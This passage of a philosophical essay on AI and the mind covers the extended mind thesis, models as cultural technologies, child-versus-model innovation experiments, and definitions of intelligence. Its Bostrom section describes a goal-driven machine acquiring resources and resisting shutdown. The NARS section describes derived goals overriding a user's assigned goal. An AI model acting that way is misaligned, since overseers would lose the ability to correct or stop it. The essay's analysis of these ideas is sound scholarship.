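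Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* quotes a sceptic, Jara-Ettinger, who asks whether people who don't use ChatGPT are so different from those who do. The question is fair, but it doesn't disprove the general thesis, because Otto's notebook may be part of his mind even though Inga does well without one.

### Coupled to a mind or part of one

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that defenders of the thesis confuse being coupled to a mind with being part of it. Two things are coupled when each affects the other. Lungs depend on the air in a room, but the room is not part of the lungs. Adams and Aizawa parody this reasoning by asking why a pencil thinks that two and two make four, and answering that it is coupled to a mathematician.

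Clark replies that the pencil doesn't need to think to be part of a thinking system, any more than a single neuron does. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly argues that a diagram on paper can help construct a proof without understanding it. So an AI could take part in a person's thinking even if it understood nothing.

This answers the joke but not quite the charge, because it leaves open which coupled things are parts of a mind. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", some feature that sets thinking apart from other processes. They suggest that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only by convention. Braga and Logan would probably like this suggestion, since they believe that a computer's output gets its meaning from people. But a Venn diagram also has its meaning by convention, and picturing one is surely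 part of thinking.

Clark and Chalmers have a better defence, which is that Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because it functions as his memory, not merely because he depends on it. Some recent arguments about AI are more open to the objection. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation were disoriented without it, but accept that a person can also depend on something that is only a tool.

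Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues put more weight on an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI. The participants kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI had become part of how the participants thought, but it seems to be evidence against that. If Otto loses his notebook, he loses the beliefs in it. A bias that remains after the AI is removed is in the person's brain, as it would be if a bad teacher had put it there.

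Zhao tries to separate integration from tool use by measurement, and sets three criteria. The person and the AI must each adapt to the other, for at least six months. The AI must also reproduce the person's own performance at some mental task, including in new situations, and it must play a causal part in what the person actually does. Zhao expresses the first criterion as

I(H; A) > τ

Here H is the state of the person, A is the state of the AI, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about either state from the other. The sum has to exceed a threshold, τ. A spell-checker falls below the threshold because its state hardly depends on how its user's thinking develops.

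Mutual adaptation doesn't answer Adams and Aizawa's objection, though. Two chess rivals who study each other's games for years come to reflect each other but still have separate minds. The criteria for mutual adaptation also exclude Otto's notebook, which doesn't learn, so they describe a different relation from the one Clark and Chalmers meant. Zhao says that neither of the studies he cites for mutual adaptation measured everything it requires. He also says that most of the "skills" in which people now record their own personalities are static descriptions.

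### Opaque, unreliable and built by somebody else

Otto can read every page of his notebook, but Maya can't see why her assistant recommended one restaurant over another, and its answer may be wrong. These are good reasons for caution, but weaker reasons for saying the assistant is outside her mind.

An AI's errors don't rule it out as part of a person's mind. On Clark and Chalmers' account, a false entry in a trusted notebook, such as the one about 51st Street, is a false belief, and all minds have false beliefs. An AI's opacity doesn't rule it out either, since no one can inspect how their own memory produces a name, and people have biases they would reject if they noticed them.

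If automatic trust is the test, then, uncomfortably, an AI becomes part of a careless user's mind but not the mind of a careful user who checks everything. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which most participants who consulted an AI adopted its answers even when those answers were wrong. If automatic trust were sufficient, AI would already be part of many people's minds. But, as Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also note, patients accept a confident doctor's diagnosis in the same way, so trust can be at most one condition among several.

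Their main worry is about whose interests the AI serves. Otto's notebook serves only his purposes, but a company may design an assistant to keep people using it. Their term for the result is "cognitive colonization", in which objectives chosen by outsiders become part of how a person thinks. She experiences the results as her own judgement, so she has no occasion to refuse them as she could refuse advice or a sales pitch.

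They need to explain why this is worse than an ordinary bias, which is also part of a person and may also work against her. They answer that a bias in the brain is "native" and an AI never is, even for someone who grew up with it, because nativeness is "a claim about the substrate", the material that carries out the thinking. This is an odd answer from defenders of an extended mind, since the parity principle was supposed to make the material irrelevant. Control would be a better basis for the distinction, because a company can alter Maya's assistant overnight for its own benefit and nobody can do that to her brain.

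Whether the thesis is true matters most in practice when someone interferes with the tools a person relies on. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person. If a company deletes the memory of Maya's assistant, her complaint is ordinarily about a product, but if that memory is part of her mind, it is closer to a complaint about an injury.

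### Assistants that act for themselves

Unlike a notebook, an AI agent makes plans and carries them out. On Clark and Chalmers's view, this would not by itself prevent it from being part of someone's mind, because they allow that even another person can be. Their examples include a partner in an unusually interdependent couple, a secretary, and a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes to eat.

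However, the waiter example applies to only some of the waiter's thinking. His memory of the customer's favourite dishes may count as the customer's own memory, but his decision to look for another job doesn't count as the customer's decision. Similarly, Maya's agent could hold some of her beliefs while most of what it does isn't part of her thinking.

Claude's work on the zeta function is a clearer case. The people in charge hadn't accepted its many failed ideas beforehand, so there is little reason to count those ideas as the people's own thoughts. The more independently a system operates, the less of its work can plausibly belong to the user's mind. The thesis therefore fits an assistant that remembers things for its user better than it fits the agents that now attract the most attention.

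Much everyday use lies in between, as when a writer begins a sentence, the model finishes it, and the writer changes two words. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for cases like this, which they place between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend outside the person. The word helps describe how such a sentence came about, but it does not establish how much of the thinking was the writer's.

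### Whether parity admits machine minds

The thesis seems to support Braga and Logan because it makes tools literal extensions of people, but the argument for it depends on what a process does, regardless of what carries it out. *Extended active inference* quotes a passage in which Clark wrote that parity helps to free us from "mere biochauvinistic prejudices".

Anyone who accepts the parity principle cannot deny that a process is cognitive just because it lacks brain chemistry, an objection Braga and Logan raise against computers. If Claude's share of the work on Alpöge's proof had happened in Alpöge's head, everyone would have called it thinking.

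Still, the parity principle by itself only supports extending a mind that already exists. Otto's notebook has no desires of its own, so the wish to see the exhibition has to come from Otto. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". Braga and Logan could accept this and say that Claude is at most an outlying part of Alpöge's mind.

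Clark's reason for putting the organism at the centre may not last, though. He called the organism the core and "currently the most active element" of the system, but in the work on the zeta function, the people were not the most active element. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* already proposed the reverse, with a machine at the centre and people extending its cognition.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model could be in Otto's position. They built "Digital Andy" from one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and a database of 58 of Clark's publications, totaling nearly a million words. When someone asks a question, a separate application finds the passages closest to it in meaning and passes them to the model along with the question. The database seems to play the same role for the model as the notebook does for Otto.

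They found two problems with the comparison. The first was that the model could already produce some of the information in the database without consulting it. With neither the database nor any special instructions, it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about a Germanic name. When they told it to impersonate Clark, still without the database, it identified Otto correctly. They decided that this overlap did not matter as long as the model used the passages it received. Someone who can multiply 777 by 999 in her head may still use pencil and paper, and if the paper is part of her thinking, it remains so even though she could do without it.

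The second, more serious problem was that Digital Andy only receives what the application sends, whereas Otto decides to open his notebook. The model could equally be described as part of the application's extended system. Smart and colleagues therefore concluded that Digital Andy was not an extended system, although they did not all agree on how much this problem mattered. They added that the problem does not arise for models that decide when to search or use a tool, as agents now routinely do.

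*The Library Theorem* (2026) goes further and describes a language model with an indexed file store as "a different cognitive system", not just a model with a tool. But this assumes that the model was already cognitive. Smart and colleagues are more careful, and let readers who dislike the word "cognitive" substitute "computational". The argument still works with that substitution, but it no longer supports any conclusion about minds.

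The argument from parity to machine minds also requires functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Zhao says explicitly that his theory depends on functionalism. Clark and Chalmers rely on something close to it when they say that the entry in Otto's notebook is a belief because of how it guides him. If they are right about beliefs, a machine could also have beliefs, provided its states played the whole role.

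A large part of a belief's role is to help a person get what he wants. Otto's belief takes him to 53rd Street only because he wants to see the exhibition. The parity principle can't establish whether a machine's goals amount to wants, and Deacon would say they don't unless they matter to the machine. The principle also doesn't show that a machine has experiences, because Clark and Chalmers allow that experience may depend on the brain alone.

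Braga and Logan can therefore accept that Otto's notebook is part of his mind and still deny that machines have minds, but they have to base that denial on purpose or experience. They also don't need the extended mind thesis to call AI an extension of human intelligence. McLuhan called the wheel an extension of the foot without having to show that it does everything a foot does.

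## The case that AI models are a way of sharing human knowledge

Engineers build a language model from the writing of millions of strangers, whereas Otto's notebook holds only what Otto wrote in it. If the model extends anyone's thinking, it may therefore extend everybody's at once, as a library does. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They see a large model as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and they consider the debate over whether large models are intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

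### Libraries and prices

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the article's four authors, defines a cultural technology on his website as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing, printing and sound recording do (Shalizi, 2025). He thinks language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval", and he calls this view "Gopnikism", after his co-author Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist.

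A social technology coordinates what people do. The article's examples are markets, bureaucracies and democracies, and its clearest case is a price, as the economist Friedrich Hayek understood it. If frost destroys half of Brazil's coffee crop, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Oslo orders less without hearing about the frost. The price is useful because it leaves out nearly everything about how coffee reaches Oslo. Farrell and colleagues call such a summary lossy, meaning that it is selective and that nobody can reconstruct the original from it.

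A lossy summary can omit information that matters a great deal. Central banks, for example, used to follow a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the 2008 financial crisis was building.

### How a model compresses and recombines

The adjustable numbers in a language model preserve patterns in the training text but lose most of its exact wording. Farrell and colleagues compare the result to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Where detail is missing, a JPEG looks blurred, whereas a language model fills the gap with something plausible, which is one reason it may cite a book that does not exist.

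The numbers in a language model also allow it to transform text in ways a library can't, such as turning a tenancy agreement into a sonnet. Farrell and colleagues compare models to markets and bureaucracies as well as libraries because all of them reorganise information as well as store it.

People also contribute after the first stage of training. Tens of thousands of workers rate the model's answers, and users draw on their own knowledge to write good prompts. According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the answers. The chatbot seems to be a single person because people have always used invented characters to pass on information. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

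This describes a chatbot's conversation better than an agent's work, because an agent can do things in the world, such as booking a flight, that a fictional character like Peter Rabbit cannot. The account of training is also incomplete. Models learn from human judgements when workers choose between answers, but they also learn from facts about the code they write when a program runs it and reports a crash.

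Compressing information can take intelligence, as it did when Kepler replaced long tables of planetary positions with three laws. Compression alone therefore doesn't distinguish a model from a mind. Farrell and colleagues argue that people differ from models because they also perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and choose new goals.

They accept that an artificial system could in principle do this, since human brains do. But they claim that existing systems were very far from it in 2025 and that making large models larger would not change this. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Farrell and Shalizi go further, calling it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier concession. If some future machine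 could be an agent, then whether a large model can become part of one is an engineering question, which can't be settled by the category the model belongs to now.

Farrell and colleagues think large models may matter as much as print did, for good and ill, so they do not mean "cultural technology" as a belittling term. Because models are most accurate about what is common in their training text and least accurate about what is rare or new, they might make culture more uniform, much as the sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would. As a remedy, the article suggests building many models with different perspectives and letting them debate each other. Farrell and Shalizi use "singularity" to mean a drastic change in society, without the self-improving machines that Vinge had in mind. They date it to the Industrial Revolution, two centuries ago, and expect AI to be another stage of the same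 upheaval.

### Lanier and the people in the data

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argues in his April 2023 New Yorker essay *There Is No A.I.* that AI does not exist. In a passage that Goforth quotes in *Think of AI as a tool*, Lanier calls the technology "an innovative form of social collaboration" and compares GPT-4 to a version of Wikipedia with much more data, "mashed together using statistics".

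A summary of Lanier's UCTV talk *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) describes his view as an inversion of figure and ground. People usually focus on the machine and forget who supplied the data. Lanier wants them to focus on the suppliers and treat the machine as background, which is close to what Braga and Logan took from Rushkoff.

He proposes "data dignity", in which software would identify the people whose contributions most influenced a given output, and those who wished could receive credit for it. In some versions, according to byandell's notes on the essay, they could also be paid. If someone asked for a picture of a lighthouse in a storm, the painters whose work shaped the picture would share a small fee. Farrell and Shalizi believe anyone with the right access to the model and its training text could trace these influences.

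Even tracing a model's output perfectly to its human sources would not settle whether the model is intelligent. A historian may cite someone else for every claim in her book, but she still wrote it. "Collaboration" also overstates what happened, because most of the people whose writing trained GPT-4 did not know they were contributing to anything, unlike Wikipedia's editors, who know they are writing an encyclopedia together.

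Lanier's reason for describing AI this way is more convincing. He told UnHerd that treating AI as an alien intelligence "reduces our choices and has a way of paralysing us". If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a person who sees it as a creature may ask what it wants, while a person who sees it as a collection of human writing will ask where the advice came from and who could remove it. Those last two questions are often more useful, but someone who believes the machine is intelligent can ask them too.

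### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity to make a point about cause and effect, though people often mistake it for a claim about what AI is. In a September 2025 guide to their April essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that benefits and harms come when people deploy a technology, not when someone invents it, and that several slow steps separate the two. A company has to turn a model into a product, users have to learn what it is good for, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

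Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, shows how long the last step can take.

A breakthrough in AI would not refute this thesis, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that a disappointing model should not count as evidence for it either. They prefer to discuss capability and power rather than "intelligence" and "superintelligence", which they consider slippery concepts (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A system may be very capable and still have little power if people control what it can do.

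Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that biology fixes what people can do. They believe human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, and AI is now one of those tools. A fair test would therefore compare AI with people using computers, and better AI would often improve the performance of both. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because they could turn out to be wrong. Chess is a reason for caution because AI far outperforms people at it, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect few other tasks to be like it.

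The job application shows how much these positions differ. For Farrell and colleagues, the applicant is working with a compressed form of other people's letters. Lanier adds that the people who wrote them should be identifiable and perhaps paid. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on employers, who receive five hundred polished letters and have to find another way to choose among applicants. A person could accept any one of these points and reject the other two.

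### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Only Farrell and colleagues need to show that models lack something that minds have. The best-known experimental evidence for this comes from Gopnik's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish imitation, which passes on existing knowledge, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. A culture needs both, because without innovators there would be nothing worth imitating.

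Imitation in this sense allows some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a longer ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation, by contrast, goes beyond what existing examples suggest.

In the first experiment, Yiu and colleagues tested innovation by asking people to solve a problem without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. People could choose a ruler, which they associate with compasses but which doesn't help; a teapot, whose round bottom they could trace; or a stove, which is irrelevant. To test imitation, the researchers showed the same objects and asked which one went best with a compass. The correct answer was the ruler.

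The participants were 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. Yiu and colleagues gave the same text to five language models and presented each problem six times, because the order of the options could change a model's answer.

| | Object that goes with the usual tool | Object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
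| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The last score, from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, is far worse than chance, since random picks among three objects would be right a third of the time. We would expect this if word associations were biasing the model towards the ruler.

GPT-4 scored about nine points below the children, but with samples this small the margin of error on that difference is about as large, so the experiment is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse than a child. When Yiu and colleagues discuss GPT-4 by itself, they claim only that it was less innovative than adults. The preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), did not include GPT-4 and described the models as "much less capable than both adults and children", whereas the final version says "less capable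 than humans".

The second experiment used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough and sometimes it takes a combination. The machine and the word are invented, so nobody can solve the puzzle from memory. Four-year-olds tried out blocks, discovered the rule and made the machine go. Yiu and colleagues described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models did not work out the correct rules.

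The models' task was not quite the same, because the children chose their own trials and the models only read about them. It tested whether a model could draw the right conclusion from evidence, but not what the model would have done with the blocks. The ability to act on the world is not enough by itself, though. Yiu and colleagues also tested two reinforcement learning programs, which learn by acting, and found them extremely limited compared with the children.

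The language models behind these results are all several generations old, and the gap between text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 shows how quickly a conclusion about "language models" can go out of date. A good score from a current model on the published problems would also be hard to interpret, because the problems and their answers have been online since 2023. A fair test today would need to test current models on a machine that nobody has written about. Yiu and colleagues had already run into this problem when some models cited the laboratory's earlier blicket papers as the source of their answers.

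### People learn from others too

People, like AI models, get most of their knowledge from other people. Hardly anyone has checked that the Earth goes round the Sun, and no chemistry student rediscovers the periodic table. If learning from others meant that a learner only passed on culture, a well-read historian would have no intelligence of her own. So the fact that a model learned from people doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

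Farrell and colleagues agree that people learn from others, and suggest that this may be the secret of our evolutionary success. They could reply that people also test what they hear. Yiu and colleagues cite evidence that children at first accept what others tell them, then revise it when other evidence directly contradicts it. For example, a girl whose uncle tells her that all wood floats will believe him until a piece of ebony sinks in her bath. A model trained only on text cannot test the claim by putting wood in water.

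This is a good reply, but it replaces the argument from origin with one about whether a learner can correct what it has learned. People vary a lot in this ability. Both children and adults sometimes copy every step of a demonstration uncritically, even steps that plainly do nothing. Psychologists call this overimitation. A few specialists do much of the testing that keeps human knowledge accurate, and everyone else relies on them.

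Some machines can now check things too. When an agent writes a program, runs it and gets an error, it has learned something, at least about a computer, and it usually tries something else. But the numbers inside the model normally stay the same while people use it. Unless the agent saves a note, or engineers use the episode in later training, the next copy of the model may make the same mistake, whereas a child can learn from what she tries without anyone retraining her.

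### What would count against the view

Farrell and colleagues say what intelligent agents do, which makes it fairly clear what would prove them wrong about a given system. Suppose an AI ran a chemistry laboratory, chose its own experiments, noticed a result that contradicted the textbooks, gave up the textbook account and correctly predicted what happened next. If it kept this up for a year, with later discoveries building on earlier ones, it would be very odd to describe it as a way of looking up what chemists already knew.

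A single discovery would be weaker evidence, because Farrell and colleagues expect models to find connections that no person has noticed. They can therefore treat isolated successes, including many new mathematical proofs, as recombinations of human work. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds a requirement from the study of cultural evolution. Human knowledge accumulates because people understand why a new solution is better than the old one and can explain it to others, who then start from there. A machine would similarly have to recognise its own advance, explain it and build on it.

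Defenders of the view could still say that the laboratory system was not a large model, since the 2025 article already sets aside robots and "more agentive systems." That would preserve the definition but remove most of its interest. If the language model inside an agent chose the experiments and interpreted the results, it would be doing much of what the article says only intelligent agents can do.

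Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that systems have come this far even in computer science, where experiments don't need a physical laboratory. The list of their essays, *At a glance*, includes "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", from August 2026, though the evidence is early, according to its subtitle, and comes from only two case studies. If agents started making discoveries in this way, Lanier could still ask that the people whose writing trained them be paid, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still expect hospitals and factories to take years to use the results, but Farrell and colleagues would have to give up the comparison with a library catalogue.

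## The case that intelligence needs no human-like attributes

Farrell and colleagues expect an intelligent agent to test and revise its beliefs as people do, and Braga and Logan expect it to have feelings and a self. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing had already questioned taking human beings as the model in this way. He asked whether machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does.

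Turing raised the objection that a machine could think well, but in its own way, and so fail his test. In the Turing test, which he called the imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing considered the objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did pass. He treated passing as enough to establish thinking, but not as a requirement for it.

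### Turing's reply to Lady Lovelace

Braga and Logan's comparison of computers with abacuses is a version of a much older objection. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe that a machine could learn, but did not show that none could.

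One version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the claim rested on an assumption common among philosophers and mathematicians, the fallacy that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Braga and Logan's view that logic can only restate what people already know rests on the same assumption.

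Surprising output is weak evidence that a machine is intelligent, since dice rolls are surprising too. But it does show that a machine can produce something the person who asked for it had not already thought of.

Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each built for one narrow purpose. Braga and Logan's list of attributes is a more careful version of this one. Critics can answer it by denying that intelligence needs the attributes or by trying to build machines that have them. People on the same side of the debate often treat these answers as one, but they conflict. Anyone who tries to build the attributes because they think intelligence requires them has accepted Braga and Logan's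 main premise.

### Intelligence as a sum over environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most exact statement of the view that intelligence needs no human-like attributes. In it, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They avoid definitions that mention imagination, creativity or consciousness, because each of these words would itself need defining. They count knowledge towards intelligence only if the agent can use it effectively for some purpose, so a library is not intelligent merely because it contains a lot of knowledge.

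In their set-up, an agent repeatedly acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns this after a while and changes its guess.

Legg and Hutter then add up how well the agent does everywhere:

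Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer program can describe, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
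- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments weigh more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people expect the series 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10. A longer formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

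Suppose there were only two environments, one described in 2 bits and the other in 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A does well in the first and badly in the second. Agent B does moderately well in the first and perfectly in the second.

| | Score in the first environment | Score in the second environment | Υ with lengths of 2 and 5 bits | Υ with lengths of 5 and 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
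| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

With the original lengths, A is the more intelligent agent. But the length of a description depends on the language used. In a language where the second environment takes 2 bits to describe and the first takes 5, B is by far the more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of language hardly matters. A program written for one machine will run on another if a fixed-length translator is added, and they expect this translator to be short for any reasonable pair of machines. A few extra bits are negligible in a million-bit description of an environment. But the environments with the shortest descriptions get most of the weight, and a difference of only ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold. The choice of language can't change the ranking when one agent does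 better in every environment. If B had scored 0.95 in the first environment, it would have come out ahead in both languages.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also criticizes the weighting. It supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness admit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

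These problems matter to anyone who wants to rank agents, but they matter less to the argument with Braga and Logan, which depends on what the formula leaves out. The formula has no term for emotion, selfhood or humour, and Legg and Hutter place no limits on what goes on inside the agent, which may be a program or a person pressing buttons. Fear might well raise an animal's score by keeping it away from cliffs, but only the avoided falls would count towards that score. On this definition, emotion may help an agent achieve intelligence, but it is not part of intelligence.

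The definition still produces sensible scores for some familiar cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards gets a higher one because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Braga and Logan would also deny that Deep Blue is intelligent, but they would point to its lack of feeling rather than its narrowness.

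Legg and Hutter do require a goal, because without one, they say, an agent's intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. But the reward comes from outside the agent, and it makes no difference who chose it or whether the agent cares about it. Deacon could accept all of this and still say that they have defined something other than intelligence, and no definition can prove him wrong. But Legg and Hutter have described a general ability precisely without mentioning the human-like attributes, so Braga and Logan have to argue that those attributes are essential, not assume it.

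### Skill without wisdom or creativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about values. In his 2012 orthogonality thesis, he proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In his best-known example, a machine far more capable than any person has the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

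Braga and Logan would call this machine unwise, and Bostrom could agree. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so part of the thesis is true by definition. The rest is a substantive claim that a machine could become extremely good at planning without its goals becoming any more sensible. Anyone who thinks that any sufficiently clever being would come to see what is worth wanting must reject this claim. Human history is a poor guide here, because the very clever people who have pursued terrible ends all started with human emotions and a human upbringing.

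If Bostrom is right, a machine with almost any goal that somebody gave it would have a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because both would help it reach the goal. In that case, Logan's reassurance that AI could never take control of people, because nothing would make it want to, overlooks a possible motive.

In the special issue, Andrey Miroshnichenko made a more practical case in an article whose title begins "AI to Bypass Creativity". He was answering the common objection that software can't replace journalists because it isn't creative. Programs were already writing a great many news stories, he pointed out, and readers sometimes could not tell these from human work and often did not care. An editor who wants a report on a company's quarterly results needs speed and accuracy, and a program can provide both without creativity.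 The argument is weaker for investigative journalism, where someone has to suspect a story before there are any figures to process.

### Building the attributes instead

The AI researcher Pei Wang and two colleagues made the most direct reply to Braga and Logan in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (Wang, Liu and Dougherty, 2018). They agree that the attributes on the list are all necessary for general intelligence, but disagree that computers can't have them.

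Wang and colleagues distinguish three things that people mean by AI: a computer that behaves exactly like a human mind, one that solves particular problems that only people could solve before, and one with the same cognitive functions as a human mind. Researchers who describe their field as AGI aim at the third. Such a machine would not behave like a person, because behaviour depends on experience as well as on mechanism and the machine would not have lived a human life. Wang and colleagues compare it to fish and birds, which can see even though what they see is very different from what we see.

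Wang and colleagues accuse Braga and Logan of attacking a straw man. They say Braga and Logan assume that AGI researchers want to copy human behaviour, and then judge the field's prospects by programs built for single problems. None of Braga and Logan's 68 references comes from the AGI conferences or the AGI journal. The complaint is fair, but it shows only that Braga and Logan overlooked some research, not that the research will succeed. Wang and colleagues themselves say it is still far from its goal.

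Their own definition contrasts intelligence with computation. A program that sorts a list of names has a method that always works, and enough time and memory to carry it out. Intelligence, on their account, is the ability to adapt, using what a system has learned so far, to problems for which it has no ready method and too little time or memory. A calculator is therefore not intelligent even at arithmetic. They also measure intelligence by how quickly a system's abilities grow, which is the basis of their doubts about the singularity.

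They tried to put this into practice in NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which stores statements such as "a robin is a type of bird" and draws conclusions from pairs of them. Each statement has a frequency and a confidence. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The confidence is the amount of evidence so far divided by the amount there would be after a fixed number of further observations. If three robins out of four have flown, and the fixed number is one, then "robins fly" has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. Confidence never reaches 1, so NARS can revise any belief in response to new evidence.

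NARS also draws conclusions that strict logic does not allow. From "robins are birds" and "robins fly" it infers that birds fly, but with low confidence. Because it can't follow up everything, it gives each task and belief a priority and repeatedly picks a few at random, favouring those with higher priority.

Wang and colleagues say most of Braga and Logan's attributes follow from this design without separate programming for each. NARS has a concept of itself, which at first covers only what it can do and sense but grows with experience. Every original goal comes from a designer or user, but NARS derives further goals and treats them as independent of the goals they came from. For example, if told to keep a greenhouse warm, it might derive the goal of keeping the fuel tank full. If the second goal became strong enough, NARS might save fuel on a freezing night and let the greenhouse get cold.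 Wang and colleagues regard this property as the core of autonomy and creativity, though they admit it makes the system harder to control.

Emotion in NARS begins with a comparison between how things are and the system's goals. NARS does this for individual statements and keeps a running total. A good match counts as positive emotion and a bad one as negative. Events with strongly positive or negative values get more attention, and the system is readier to take on new tasks when it is satisfied. Wang and colleagues use "curiosity" to mean a goal that leads NARS to explore without a stated purpose. They had not yet tried to produce imagination, aesthetics or humour.

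They think this also answers Lovelace's objection. They credit NARS, rather than its designers, with solving problems because two copies with different experiences will develop different beliefs and skills, and the designers can't predict either copy's behaviour from the design alone.

### Whether the word "emotion" is enough

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against naming parts of programs after mental abilities. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND, he suggested, should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes it understands. Without the label "emotion", the emotion mechanism in NARS is a number that summarises how well recent events match the system's goals and affects how the system divides its attention.

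NARS compares the actual situation with the desired one, and the result influences what the whole system works on next, whereas a thermostat's comparison only turns a boiler on or off. Emotion seems to play a similar role in people. Marsh's patient kept his knowledge when he lost his emotions but could no longer make decisions. If this was because nothing seemed to him to matter more than anything else, a mechanism that gives some things more weight would supply part of what he was missing. NARS is therefore a relevant reply to the claim that a computer can't do what emotion does for human reasoning, although Wang and colleagues claim only preliminary versions of these attributes.

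The emotion mechanism in NARS is a weak reply to the claim that a computer feels no pleasure or pain. Wang and colleagues expect critics to call these emotions "fake", and answer that the core meaning of emotion words is functional rather than biological. But the critics deny this. Toothache has the function of making people seek treatment, yet most sufferers would say that the main thing about it is that it hurts. The mechanism also fails to meet Deacon's requirement. A low score changes what NARS does next, but its survival does not depend on achieving its goals.

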